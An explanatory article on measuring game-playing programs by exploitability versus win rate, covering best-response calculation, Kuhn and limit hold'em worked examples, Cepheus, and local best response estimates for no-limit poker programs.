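# Exploitability and win rate as measures of learned game strategies

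## Background: two ways to score a game-playing program

Exploitability and win rate are two measures of how well a program plays a game. Win rate is the share of games the program wins against a stated set of opponents or, in poker, the average number of chips it wins per hand. Exploitability is how much worse the program does than a perfect player would when each faces the opponent best able to beat it. Poker researchers have used exploitability wherever they could compute or bound it. DeepMind and OpenAI judged AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the best-known programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, mainly by games against people. A program can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, and the two measures sometimes rank a pair of programs in opposite order.

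Johanson, Waugh and colleagues write in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a researcher can evaluate a program by entering it in a tournament or by trying to work out its worst case. Tournaments are by far the more common option in AI, but their results can be hard to interpret because luck adds noise, and program A may beat B while B beats C and C beats A. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) add in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results give only a relative ranking, and that the order can depend on which other programs took part. Exploitability is an absolute measure, equal to zero for perfect play.

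### Strategies and hidden information

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face, even situations that never come up in a particular match. Machine-learning papers usually call this a "policy". A poker program may store its strategy as an enormous table of probabilities, while OpenAI Five's policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines that policy as a function from everything the program has observed so far to a probability for each action.

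In games with hidden information (also called "imperfect information"), one "situation" can cover many states of the game. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, a poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, so states that differ only in those cards look identical to her. Game theorists group the states a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*, and a strategy has to assign one set of probabilities to the whole group. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, can reach 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states but has only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, roughly one for every thousand states.

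Hidden information also makes a player's decisions depend on each other. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, give the example of a player who bets in a given situation only when she holds the best possible hand. Her opponents would know to fold whenever she bets, so she would win very little with that hand. The right way to play strong cards therefore depends on how the player handles weak ones, and a good poker strategy has to include some random bluffing.

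### Equilibrium, best response and game value

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here, a "player" is a set of interests, so a team can count as one player. Brown and Sandholm count Dota 2, which is played five against five, as a two-player game because teammates share one objective and can communicate without limit.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one fixed, known strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own; each strategy in it is a best response to the rest. Every finite game has at least one. For two-player zero-sum games there is a stronger result, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for player 1's average payoff when she plays strategy *x* and her opponent plays *y*. Then

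$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and her opponent plays a best response, so she picks the strategy that leaves her best off after that response. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing on average by revealing it, provided she keeps her individual random choices secret. Their common value *v* is the game value, the average payoff player 1 can guarantee by playing optimally. A strategy's exploitability is the difference between *v* and its average payoff against a best response. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

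This guarantee weakens once there are three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's strategy from another always form an equilibrium. In six-player poker, it is unclear whether a player who computed an equilibrium would be wise to play it. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm aimed to consistently beat elite professionals rather than to find an equilibrium.

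### Rock-paper-scissors, scored both ways

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability 1/3, and the game value is 0.

Suppose a pool of opponents (a set of opponents together with how often each turns up) plays rock 80% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 10%. People favour some throws over others, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) mentions the inability to play completely at random among the human biases that an opponent can exploit. A program that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a game. It therefore does better on this pool than the uniform mix, which averages 0 because it wins, ties and loses equally often against any throw.

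The ranking reverses when each strategy faces its best response. The best response to "always paper" is "always scissors", so "always paper" loses 1 every game, the most anyone can lose. The uniform mix still loses 0 on average.

Exploitability also varies in degree. Suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. "Always paper" beats it in half the games and loses in a quarter, for a net gain of 0.25 per game. "Always rock" breaks even, and "always scissors" loses 0.25 per game. Mixing these replies gives a weighted average of their results, so no reply does better than "always paper", and the program's exploitability is 0.25.

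| Strategy | Average payoff against the pool | Average payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.7 | −1 |
| 1/2 rock, 1/4 paper, 1/4 scissors | 0 | −0.25 |
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 |

Against this pool, the rock-heavy program in the middle row earns 0.25 × 0.7 from its papers, loses the same amount with its scissors and breaks even with its rocks. Its total is 0, the same as the uniform mix. However many games the two programs play against the pool, their average payoffs would not separate them, although only the rock-heavy one has a weakness.

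If the pool accurately represents the opponents a program will meet, "always paper" is a fine choice, since it wins an average of 0.7 a game while the uniform mix averages zero. But if the opponents shift to 80% scissors, with 10% each of rock and paper, "always paper" loses an average of 0.7 a game. More generally, *StratFormer* (2026) states that a best response earns the most against a fixed opponent but can become highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. Equilibrium play can also do better in larger games than in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform mix cannot win on average even against someone who always throws rock. Poker gives an opponent many more ways to make mistakes, and Brown and Sandholm point out that in such games an equilibrium player will profit on average when the opponent errs.

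A record of past games also may not reveal the strategy that produced it. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) considers an opponent who has thrown rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 games. If those frequencies reflect how the opponent chooses, "always scissors" should average 0.35 points a game. But if an opponent throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, the tally shows a third of each, just as it would for the equilibrium strategy, and anyone who notices the order can win every game. Finding a true best response requires knowing the opponent's rule or having some way to discover what the tally leaves out.

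### Self-play

Most of the relevant programs learned largely through self-play, which means training on games against themselves or their earlier versions. Pluribus started from random play and used no human games. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the other 20% against older versions.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows why a program should train against its older versions. Suppose a program begins with "always rock" and at each stage learns a best response to its latest version only. It moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it every time, so the program's win rate against its predecessor is always 100%. But every version has an exploitability of 1, and the program never improves. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that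 self-play can cycle like this indefinitely. A known remedy, fictitious self-play, trains each new version against a uniform mixture of all the previous ones. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

### The unit of poker results

Poker researchers report both kinds of score in milliblinds per hand, which papers abbreviate as mb/g, mbb/g or mBB/h. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and a milliblind is one thousandth of it. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 milliblinds per hand, because she forfeits the small blind, worth half a big blind, in one seat (500) and the big blind in the other (1,000). Johanson and colleagues calculate that a program that always raises does far worse, with an exploitability of about 3,698 in limit hold'em. They also cite a rule of thumb among human professionals that a strong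 player should aim to win at least 50.

The dealer has an advantage in two-player limit hold'em, which Bowling and colleagues put at between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds per hand. Players swap seats after each hand, so the advantage cancels out and the game value over a pair of hands is zero. Researchers can therefore measure exploitability without first working out the value of each seat.

Luck is a bigger problem for measuring win rate. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of around five big blinds, or 5,000 milliblinds. After an ordinary match of 100,000 hands, the 95% confidence interval for the average result is still about ±31 milliblinds per hand, which is more than half of what a professional hopes to win. Exploitability calculated in full from the strategy has no such sampling error, because the calculation doesn't require playing any hands.

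### Why poker and the video games went different ways

Game size was the main reason some programs were scored by exploitability and others by win rate. Limit hold'em, with its 10¹⁴ or so decision points, was barely small enough for an exact best-response calculation. Timbers and colleagues put no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, at around 10¹⁶⁰ and call the exact calculation intractable. In StarCraft II a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game; OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each of roughly 20,000 steps. A best-response calculation also requires access to the full strategy, because it uses the program's probabilities at every decision point. Johanson and colleagues needed the cooperation of rival programs' developers to evaluate their entries, and even the easier-to-compute lower bound that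 *DeepStack* (2017) reports for no-limit poker requires full access to the action probabilities. DeepMind and OpenAI had that access to their own programs, but members of the public who met AlphaStar or OpenAI Five online could only play against them. In six-player poker, the number of players rules out the usual exploitability measure. The theory of two-player zero-sum games does apply to StarCraft's one-against-one games and to Dota, but the calculation is out of reach.

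### The same question about research

Several groups now train language models in research judgment, the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing before the work is done. The feedback is like a game result, since one idea of a pair wins. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to pick the more highly cited of two papers and scored it by how often it was right. That score is an average over a chosen set of comparisons, like a win rate over a pool. A counterpart to exploitability would require someone to search for the ideas the model misjudges worst, and something to measure the error against. Rock-paper-scissors has a game value of 0 and rules that settle who won. For research, *IdeaTaste* (2026) identifies the lack of such a fixed point as the difficulty, because an evaluation requires a reference for which choices are worth making.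 If a model can learn judgment from feedback, as other programs learned poker and StarCraft, can anyone score it by its worst case, or only by its average over examples that somebody picked?

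## Exploitability and how it is computed

### The formula

In rock-paper-scissors both seats are alike and the game value is zero. Poker favours one seat, so Johanson and colleagues define exploitability for each seat separately. Let σ₁ be a program's strategy in seat 1, b₂(σ₁) the opponent's best response to it from seat 2, u₁ the average payoff to seat 1, and v₁ the game value for seat 1. The program's exploitability in that seat is

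$$\varepsilon_1(\sigma_1) = v_1 - u_1(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1))$$

Seat 2 has the same formula with the numbers swapped. Neither quantity can be negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the game value.

In a large game nobody knows v₁ in advance, but averaging over the two seats cancels both seat values, because v₁ + v₂ = 0:

$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = \frac{u_2(\sigma_1, b_2(\sigma_1)) + u_1(b_1(\sigma_2), \sigma_2)}{2}$$

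The right-hand side contains only the winnings of the two best responses.

Many recent papers start from a related quantity called NashConv. For each player *i*, it measures how much she would gain by switching to a best response while everyone else's strategies, written σ₋ᵢ, stay as they are. It then adds up the gains:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[ \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \right]$$

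In a two-player zero-sum game the u_i(σ) terms cancel, so NashConv is twice the exploitability. OpenSpiel, a widely used software library of games, reports NashConv, and *StratFormer* halves it to get a figure per player. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, likewise divide the sum by the number of players. Comparing numbers across papers requires checking which convention each one uses, because a factor of two is far larger than many reported improvements. Fan and Farina's main result, for example, is a reduction of a little over 15%.

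No term in NashConv can be negative, since a player can always keep her current strategy. The sum is therefore zero only when every term is zero, which means the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game with alternating seats, a strategy with zero exploitability never loses on average, and one with an exploitability of 10 milliblinds per hand loses at most 10 on average. Exploitability limits these losses but doesn't measure how much the strategy will win from a weak opponent. With three or more players, a NashConv of zero still means the strategies form an equilibrium, but a player using an equilibrium strategy can lose on average if the other players change theirs.

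### Finding a best response

Trying every counter-strategy is infeasible even in small games. Bowling and colleagues note that Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, has more than 10⁸⁶ strategies that involve no randomness. The standard method instead builds the best response one decision at a time, working backwards from the game's possible endings.

This is possible because the program's strategy is fixed. The program chooses its actions with set probabilities, so it behaves like another source of chance, similar to the shuffled deck, and only its opponent still has choices to make.

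1. Start at the beginning of the game with a list of the hands the program might hold and the probability of each.
2. Move down through every sequence of play. Whenever the program acts, multiply each entry in the list by the probability that it would take that action with that hand. Johanson and colleagues call the entries "reach probabilities".
3. At each end of the game, multiply the payoff against each possible hand by that hand's reach probability, and add up the results.
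4. Move back towards the start. Where the program or the deck acts, add the values of the branches. Where the best responder acts, keep the action with the highest value.
5. The value that arrives back at the start is the best response's average payoff. Repeat for the other seat and average the two.

The choice in step 4 has to be the same for every state in an information set, because a best responder knows the program's strategy but not its cards. If the calculation let her choose separately for each hand the program might hold, she would in effect see its cards, and the computed exploitability would be too high.

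### A worked example

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in one chip and takes one card. Player 1 then bets a chip or passes. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds and loses the chip already put in, or calls, and the higher card wins two chips. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, and the higher card wins one chip. If player 2 bets instead, player 1 folds or calls. Each player can face two decisions with each of the three cards, so the game has 12 information sets.

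Suppose a program chooses each action with probability 1/2 regardless of its card, and the best responder is in seat 2 with the queen. The program is equally likely to have the jack or the king, and it bets half the time with either, so the reach probabilities after a bet are 1/4 for each card. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a value of 1/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 0. Folding loses one chip against either card, for a value of −1/2, so she calls.

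If the program passes, the reach probabilities are again 1/4 and 1/4. If she passes too, she expects 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. If she bets, the program folds half the time, which is worth 1/4 to her. It calls the other half, and then her wins against the jack cancel her losses to the king. Betting is therefore worth 1/4, so she bets. She earns a total of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 with the queen.

The table gives the same calculation for all three cards. Each entry already includes the probability that the program bets or passes, so the best entry after a bet and the best entry after a pass can be added directly.

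| Responder's card | Fold to a bet | Call a bet | Pass after a pass | Bet after a pass | Sum of the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Queen | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| King | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.75 |

She gets each card a third of the time, so her best response from seat 2 wins an average of 1.25 / 3 ≈ 0.417 chips per hand. From seat 1, her best response is to always bet, which earns −0.5 chips with the jack, 0.5 with the queen and 1.5 with the king, an average of 0.5. The random program's exploitability is the average of 0.417 and 0.5, or about 0.458 chips per hand. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report the same figure, 0.4583, for uniform random play in *BluffJAX*, a software suite of hidden-information games.

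Kuhn poker is simple enough that its game value is known. Under optimal play, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The random program falls 0.361 short of the game value in seat 1 and 0.556 short in seat 2. These shortfalls also average 0.458, because v₁ and v₂ cancel.

A random program's bets don't depend on its card, so its reach probabilities stay equal. Reach probabilities matter more when the program bets differently with different cards. Suppose the program, in seat 1, always bets with the king, never bets with the queen and bluffs with the jack half the time. If the responder holds the queen and faces a bet, the reach probabilities are 1/4 for the jack and 1/2 for the king. Calling is worth 1/2 − 1 = −0.5 and folding is worth −0.75, so she calls. If the program never bluffs, the jack's reach probability is zero, calling is worth −1 and folding is worth −0.5, so she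 should fold. If it bluffs one time in three, both choices are worth −2/3, and knowing the program's strategy no longer helps her with this decision. Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which player 1 bluffs at that rate.

### Four accelerations for hold'em

This method visits every state of the game once, which is slow in a game as large as heads-up limit hold'em. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation* puts that game at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. (Bowling and colleagues later gave 3.16 × 10¹⁷, a difference too small to affect the argument.) A machine that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to evaluate one strategy. Johanson and colleagues made four changes that reduced this to 76 days on a single processor and kept the answer exact.

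The largest speedup came from changing the order of the calculation. The program cannot see the best responder's cards, so its action probabilities are the same whichever hand she holds, but the conventional method looks them up again for each of her hands. Johanson and colleagues instead walk through a "public tree", which contains only the bets and shared cards that everyone can see. At each point they carry one list of reach probabilities for the program's hands and return a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. A player can have up to 1,326 different two-card hands in hold'em, so one lookup can replace as many as 1,326. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster in practice.

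The next improvement sped up the comparison of hands at the end of play. Once all five shared cards are on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. Because the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, the hands can be sorted by strength. The calculation keeps three running totals, for the program's hands that are weaker than, equal to and stronger than the responder's. Moving to the responder's next strongest hand changes these groups only slightly, so the calculation can update the totals instead of starting again. The players cannot both hold the same card, so the calculation also subtracts the program's hands that contain the responder's first card and those that contain the second, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which was subtracted twice. This method made evaluation 7.7 times faster.

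They also used the lack of suit rankings in poker. Three shared hearts pose the same problem as three shared spades of the same ranks, with the suits renamed. The calculation handles one case from each group of equivalent cases and weights it by the size of the group, which shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5. For example, the 22,100 possible sets of three shared cards in the second round reduce to 1,755. This works only if the program itself plays equivalent suits identically.

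Finally, Johanson and colleagues split the tree into 24,570 pieces at the start of the second round. The pieces are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Each piece takes about four and a half minutes, and 72 processors finish the job in just over a day.

### What the numbers mean

To give exploitability in hold'em a scale, Johanson and colleagues measured four strategies that ignore their cards.

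| Strategy in limit hold'em | Exploitability (milliblinds per hand) |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Call or raise with equal probability | 2,407 |
| Always raise | 3,698 |

Always folding has an exploitability of 750 milliblinds per hand, so any strategy with a higher exploitability would do better in the worst case by folding every hand. Always calling is worse because it keeps paying to see the end of hands it has little chance of winning. The human professional's target of 50 milliblinds per hand is a much smaller unit for judging serious programs. The figure for always raising also helped check the method, because it matched the result a poker forum contributor had worked out independently in 2007.

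The least exploitable program in the study could lose 135 milliblinds per hand, more than two and a half times the professional's target. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not already know the program's complete strategy would be unlikely to win that much. Exploitability is an upper limit on losses rather than a prediction of them, because a best response is calculated directly from the program's complete strategy, with no need to learn it through play.

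### Training in a simplified game

The exact calculation also let researchers check a method that most strong poker programs relied on. Full limit hold'em was too large to solve, so developers built a smaller "abstract" game that treated groups of similar hands as identical. They computed a near-equilibrium for the abstract game and played it in the real one. They hoped that a strategy hard to exploit in the abstract game would also be hard to exploit in hold'em.

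In 2009, Kevin Waugh and others showed in a toy poker game that dividing the hands into finer groups could produce a far more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues found no sign of this in limit hold'em. For each of the four ways of grouping hands they tried, a larger abstract game gave lower exploitability in the real game, although with diminishing returns.

The usual training algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), is a form of self-play. At each information set, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy's actual play, and it shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. In the abstract game, exploitability keeps falling towards zero with more iterations. Johanson and colleagues measured strategies from successive stages of training in the real game. Exploitability there dropped quickly at first and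 then rose slowly and steadily, while it was still falling in the abstract game. This happened with two different abstractions of equal size.

They call this a form of overfitting, where a model improves on its training data but gets worse on new data. Here the "training data" is a game in which the opponent also has to treat grouped hands as identical. Late training plausibly removes weaknesses that only such a restricted opponent could use, while opening others that a real opponent can find. A developer who measured progress only in the abstract game would have seen steady improvement and kept training.

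Another experiment by Johanson and colleagues suggests that the link between the abstract game and the real one was loose. They "tilted" an abstract game by giving the winner of each hand a bonus, then solved it as before. The untilted solution had an exploitability of 267.2 milliblinds per hand in the real game. A 4% bonus lowered this to 261.2 and a 7% bonus to 261.4, even though the tilted game was further from the rules of poker. They suggest that the tilt may have masked some of the errors caused by the grouping, but they regard the result as unexplained.

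The most direct evidence came a year later from a program called CFR-BR. Bowling and colleagues report that it used the same abstract game as the University of Alberta's 2011 competition entry, but searched for the abstract strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. The 2011 entry had an exploitability of 106.0 milliblinds per hand, and CFR-BR had 37.1. Roughly two-thirds of the older program's exploitability therefore came from optimizing its strategy for the abstract game rather than from the coarseness of the grouping.

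### Cepheus and the meaning of "solved"

The Alberta group's next program, Cepheus, worked on full limit hold'em rather than an abstract version. The full game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets even after the removal of equivalent suits, about a thousand times more than any hidden-information game solved before it. Memory was one obstacle, and *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes how compression cut the storage from 262 tebibytes to 10.9, small enough to spread over the disks of a computing cluster.

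The other obstacle was time, so the group used CFR+, a new version of the training algorithm. Ordinary CFR keeps a running total of how well each action has done, so an action that looked poor for a long time needs many iterations to recover even after it becomes the right choice. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so it can return to the action at once. It also goes through the whole game on every iteration, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it. The run took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 4,800 processors, equivalent to about 900 years on a single processor.

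Bowling and colleagues then used the 2011 best-response method to measure the exploitability of Cepheus, which was 0.986 milliblinds per hand. The group's 2007 competition entry had an exploitability of 298 milliblinds per hand.

The same calculation produced the bounds on the dealer's advantage. Cepheus wins 87.7 milliblinds per hand as the dealer against a best response, so the game is worth at least that much to the dealer. As the non-dealer, it loses 89.7 to a best response, so the game is worth at most that much. The difference of about 2 is Cepheus's NashConv, which is twice its exploitability.

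Bowling and colleagues describe the game as "essentially weakly solved". In 1994, Victor Allis distinguished three senses of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value from the starting position is known, weakly solved when strategies that achieve that value are also known, and strongly solved when such strategies are known for every legal position. The strong sense does not carry over to poker, because the value of a position mid-hand depends on each player's beliefs about the other's cards, and those beliefs depend on the strategies that led to that position.

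"Essentially" refers to the remaining 0.986. Bowling and colleagues imagine a person who knows the best response to Cepheus, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5,000 milliblinds per hand, the smallest average edge that she could expect to distinguish from luck at 95% confidence is

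$$1.64 \times \frac{5000}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 1.05 \text{ milliblinds per hand}$$

Cepheus is just below this threshold, so even after such a lifetime of play, the perfect opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind. However, the threshold depends on how fast humans play. A computer that played the same best response for ten times as many hands would almost certainly be ahead, so Cepheus is only a very close approximation to an equilibrium.

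### Exact exploitability in recent work

More than a decade later, researchers still compute exact exploitability mostly for small games. The largest games Fan and Farina use are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces, and a form of liar's dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice.

| Game | Information sets | Game states |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 936 | 9,457 |
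| Liar's dice (2 dice, 5 faces) | 52.4 million | 1.31 billion |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion |
| Abrupt Dark Hex 3 | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion |
| Heads-up limit hold'em (Bowling and colleagues) | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ |

Limit hold'em has about ten million times as many states as the largest of the other games. The 2011 calculation could handle a game this large partly because it was built for poker. It compares hands quickly by using their fixed order of strength, and it shrinks the game tree by treating suits as interchangeable. A general-purpose traversal can't use either shortcut. For no-limit hold'em and Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game with at least 10⁵³ information sets, Fan and Farina report results against other programs instead of exploitability.

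Other work from 2026 limits exploitability to much smaller games. *BluffJAX*, by Reddi and colleagues, uses it as the measure for only two of its ten games, Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. It scores the larger poker games by chips per hand and the rest by win rate. *StratFormer* also relies on Leduc hold'em, where its researchers could compute the exploitability of every opponent they built. The values ranged from 0.15 big blinds per hand for a slightly passive player to 1.26 for one that raises wildly.

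In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used language models to write search programs for games. They ranked the programs by tournament results across more than 400 games but computed exploitability in only three: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice. The language models wrote one component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from her actions. Adding it to the other evolved components raised exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc hold'em and also raised it in liar's dice. Li and colleagues attribute this to deception, since a best responder can choose her actions to make the program guess wrong.

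Researchers can build a long game around a small one so that they can still compute exploitability exactly. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, start with Kuhn poker or a bidding game called Goofspiel and replace each decision with a walk across a grid. To bet, for instance, a player has to reach a particular location. The resulting game has many more steps and states, and a program has to learn to navigate before it can play. But the outcome depends only on the probability that each walk ends in each action, so Lanier and colleagues can convert a learned strategy back into one for the small game and compute its exploitability there.

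### What the exact test requires

Computing exploitability requires knowing every legal action, the probability of every chance event and the payoff at every ending. Being able to play the game is not enough, because the method must also assign values to endings that may never occur in a match.

Computing exploitability also requires a fixed strategy that researchers can query quickly at every decision point its play can reach. Bowling and colleagues could not measure the exploitability of PsOpti4, an early Alberta program, because it took too long to choose each action. If a program adapts to its opponent, its probabilities change from hand to hand, so there is no single strategy to test. *StratFormer* therefore computes exploitability for its adaptive program's fixed opponents, and scores the program itself by its winnings against those opponents and against an equilibrium strategy.

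Finally, the game has to be small enough. Fan and Farina's practical test for a general method is that the information sets fit in memory and a computer can go through the whole game tree. When size is the only obstacle, researchers can still look for a good response instead of the best one, using either a limited calculation, such as local best response, or a program trained as an exploiter.

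## Estimating exploitability in games too large to search

### Any legal opponent gives a lower bound

In no-limit hold'em, where the exact calculation is out of reach, researchers can still build an opponent that plays well against one particular program and count what it wins. By definition, a best response wins at least as much from the program as any other legal strategy does. Let σ be the program's strategy and τ any counter-strategy at all. Averaged over the two seats, τ cannot win more than the program's exploitability:

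$$\frac{u_2(\sigma_1, \tau_2) + u_1(\tau_1, \sigma_2)}{2} \le \varepsilon(\sigma)$$

The left-hand side is the program's approximate exploitability, and measuring it takes only a long enough match.

If the opponent wins 3,000 milliblinds per hand, the program's exploitability is at least 3,000, no matter how the opponent chose its actions. If the opponent wins 10, or loses, the program may be close to perfect or the opponent may be bad at finding the program's mistakes, and the result doesn't show which. For example, an opponent that folds every hand loses up to 750 milliblinds per hand, which gives a lower bound of about −750, but this bound is useless because it holds for every program.

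The argument requires a legal counter-strategy, which, like a best response, can depend on the program's strategy but not on its hidden cards. The inequality applies to the opponent's true average winnings, which a match only estimates. Because that estimate includes luck, a careful claim uses the lower end of a confidence interval. If researchers try many opponents and report the highest score, luck has probably inflated that score a little, and a fair estimate requires new games with the same opponent.

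### How local best response chooses an action

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an opponent that needs little computation, to estimate the exploitability of no-limit hold'em programs. It plays ordinary hands against the program and works out each action when its turn comes, without a strategy prepared in advance.

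1. At the start of a hand, list every two-card hand the program could hold and give each the same probability. Once local best response has its own two cards, 1,225 hands remain. Poker players call this list the program's "range".
2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, then rescale the list so that it adds up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is exact.
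3. Before acting, deal out every possible combination of the remaining shared cards and calculate the average chance of beating the range.
4. Put a value on each available action, assuming that the program may fold at once but that otherwise both players will only check or call until the end of the hand.
5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

The approximation is all in step 4. Let *P* be the chips in the pot, *c* the amount needed to call, and *w* the chance of winning. Calling is worth *wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*, compared with zero for folding. For a raise of *a* chips on top of the call, let *f* be the probability that the program folds. The hands that don't fold form a new range, against which the chance of winning is *w*′. The raise is worth

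$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,\right]$$

Suppose the pot holds 4 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 big blinds. Suppose also that the program would fold half of its possible hands to a bet of 4, and that the chance of winning drops to 30% against the stronger half. Betting is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4) = 1.8 big blinds, so local best response bets.

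The estimate is the average number of chips that local best response wins over many hands. Unlike the programs it tests, local best response never groups similar hands together, so it always bases its play on its exact cards. The slowest part is querying the tested program, which has to supply its action probabilities for every hand it might hold, not just the one it was dealt. On the cluster that Lisý and Bowling used, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when local best response could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours when it considered 56 bet sizes.

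### Tests with a known answer

Lisý and Bowling first tried the method on a strategy that always calls, because the best response to it is easy to work out. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are on the table, then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three-quarters of the time, for an average net gain of half a stack. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, so the best response wins an average of a quarter of a stack, or about 50 big blinds, per hand.

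Local best response won 34 big blinds per hand when it could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in during any round. It went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even if later cards could still put it behind. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two of the four rounds, it won 49.

Local best response can win more when some of its actions are forbidden, because it looks only one action ahead and misses cases where waiting would be worth more. A true best response can never gain from such a restriction, because it is already the best of all strategies, including those the restriction allows. Researchers who use local best response therefore have to try several sets of permitted actions and keep the highest result. Each result is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, so the highest is the most informative.

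### The 2016 competition programs

Like the limit programs, the best no-limit programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together. The simplified no-limit game also allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as the most similar allowed size, a step that poker researchers call translation.

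In the 2016 competition, the margin in every match among the top three programs was less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Slumbot lost an average of 12 to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 to the other two. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older University of Alberta programs, both called Hyperborean. The table shows how much local best response won against each program, in milliblinds per hand. Where it acted only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the earlier ones.

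| Permitted actions | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Lisý and Bowling took each program's worst result, allowed for sampling error, and concluded with 97.5% confidence that every program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand. That is over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The leaders in the competition were separated by a few milliblinds per hand, but each leader tested could lose thousands per hand to an opponent who exploited its weaknesses.

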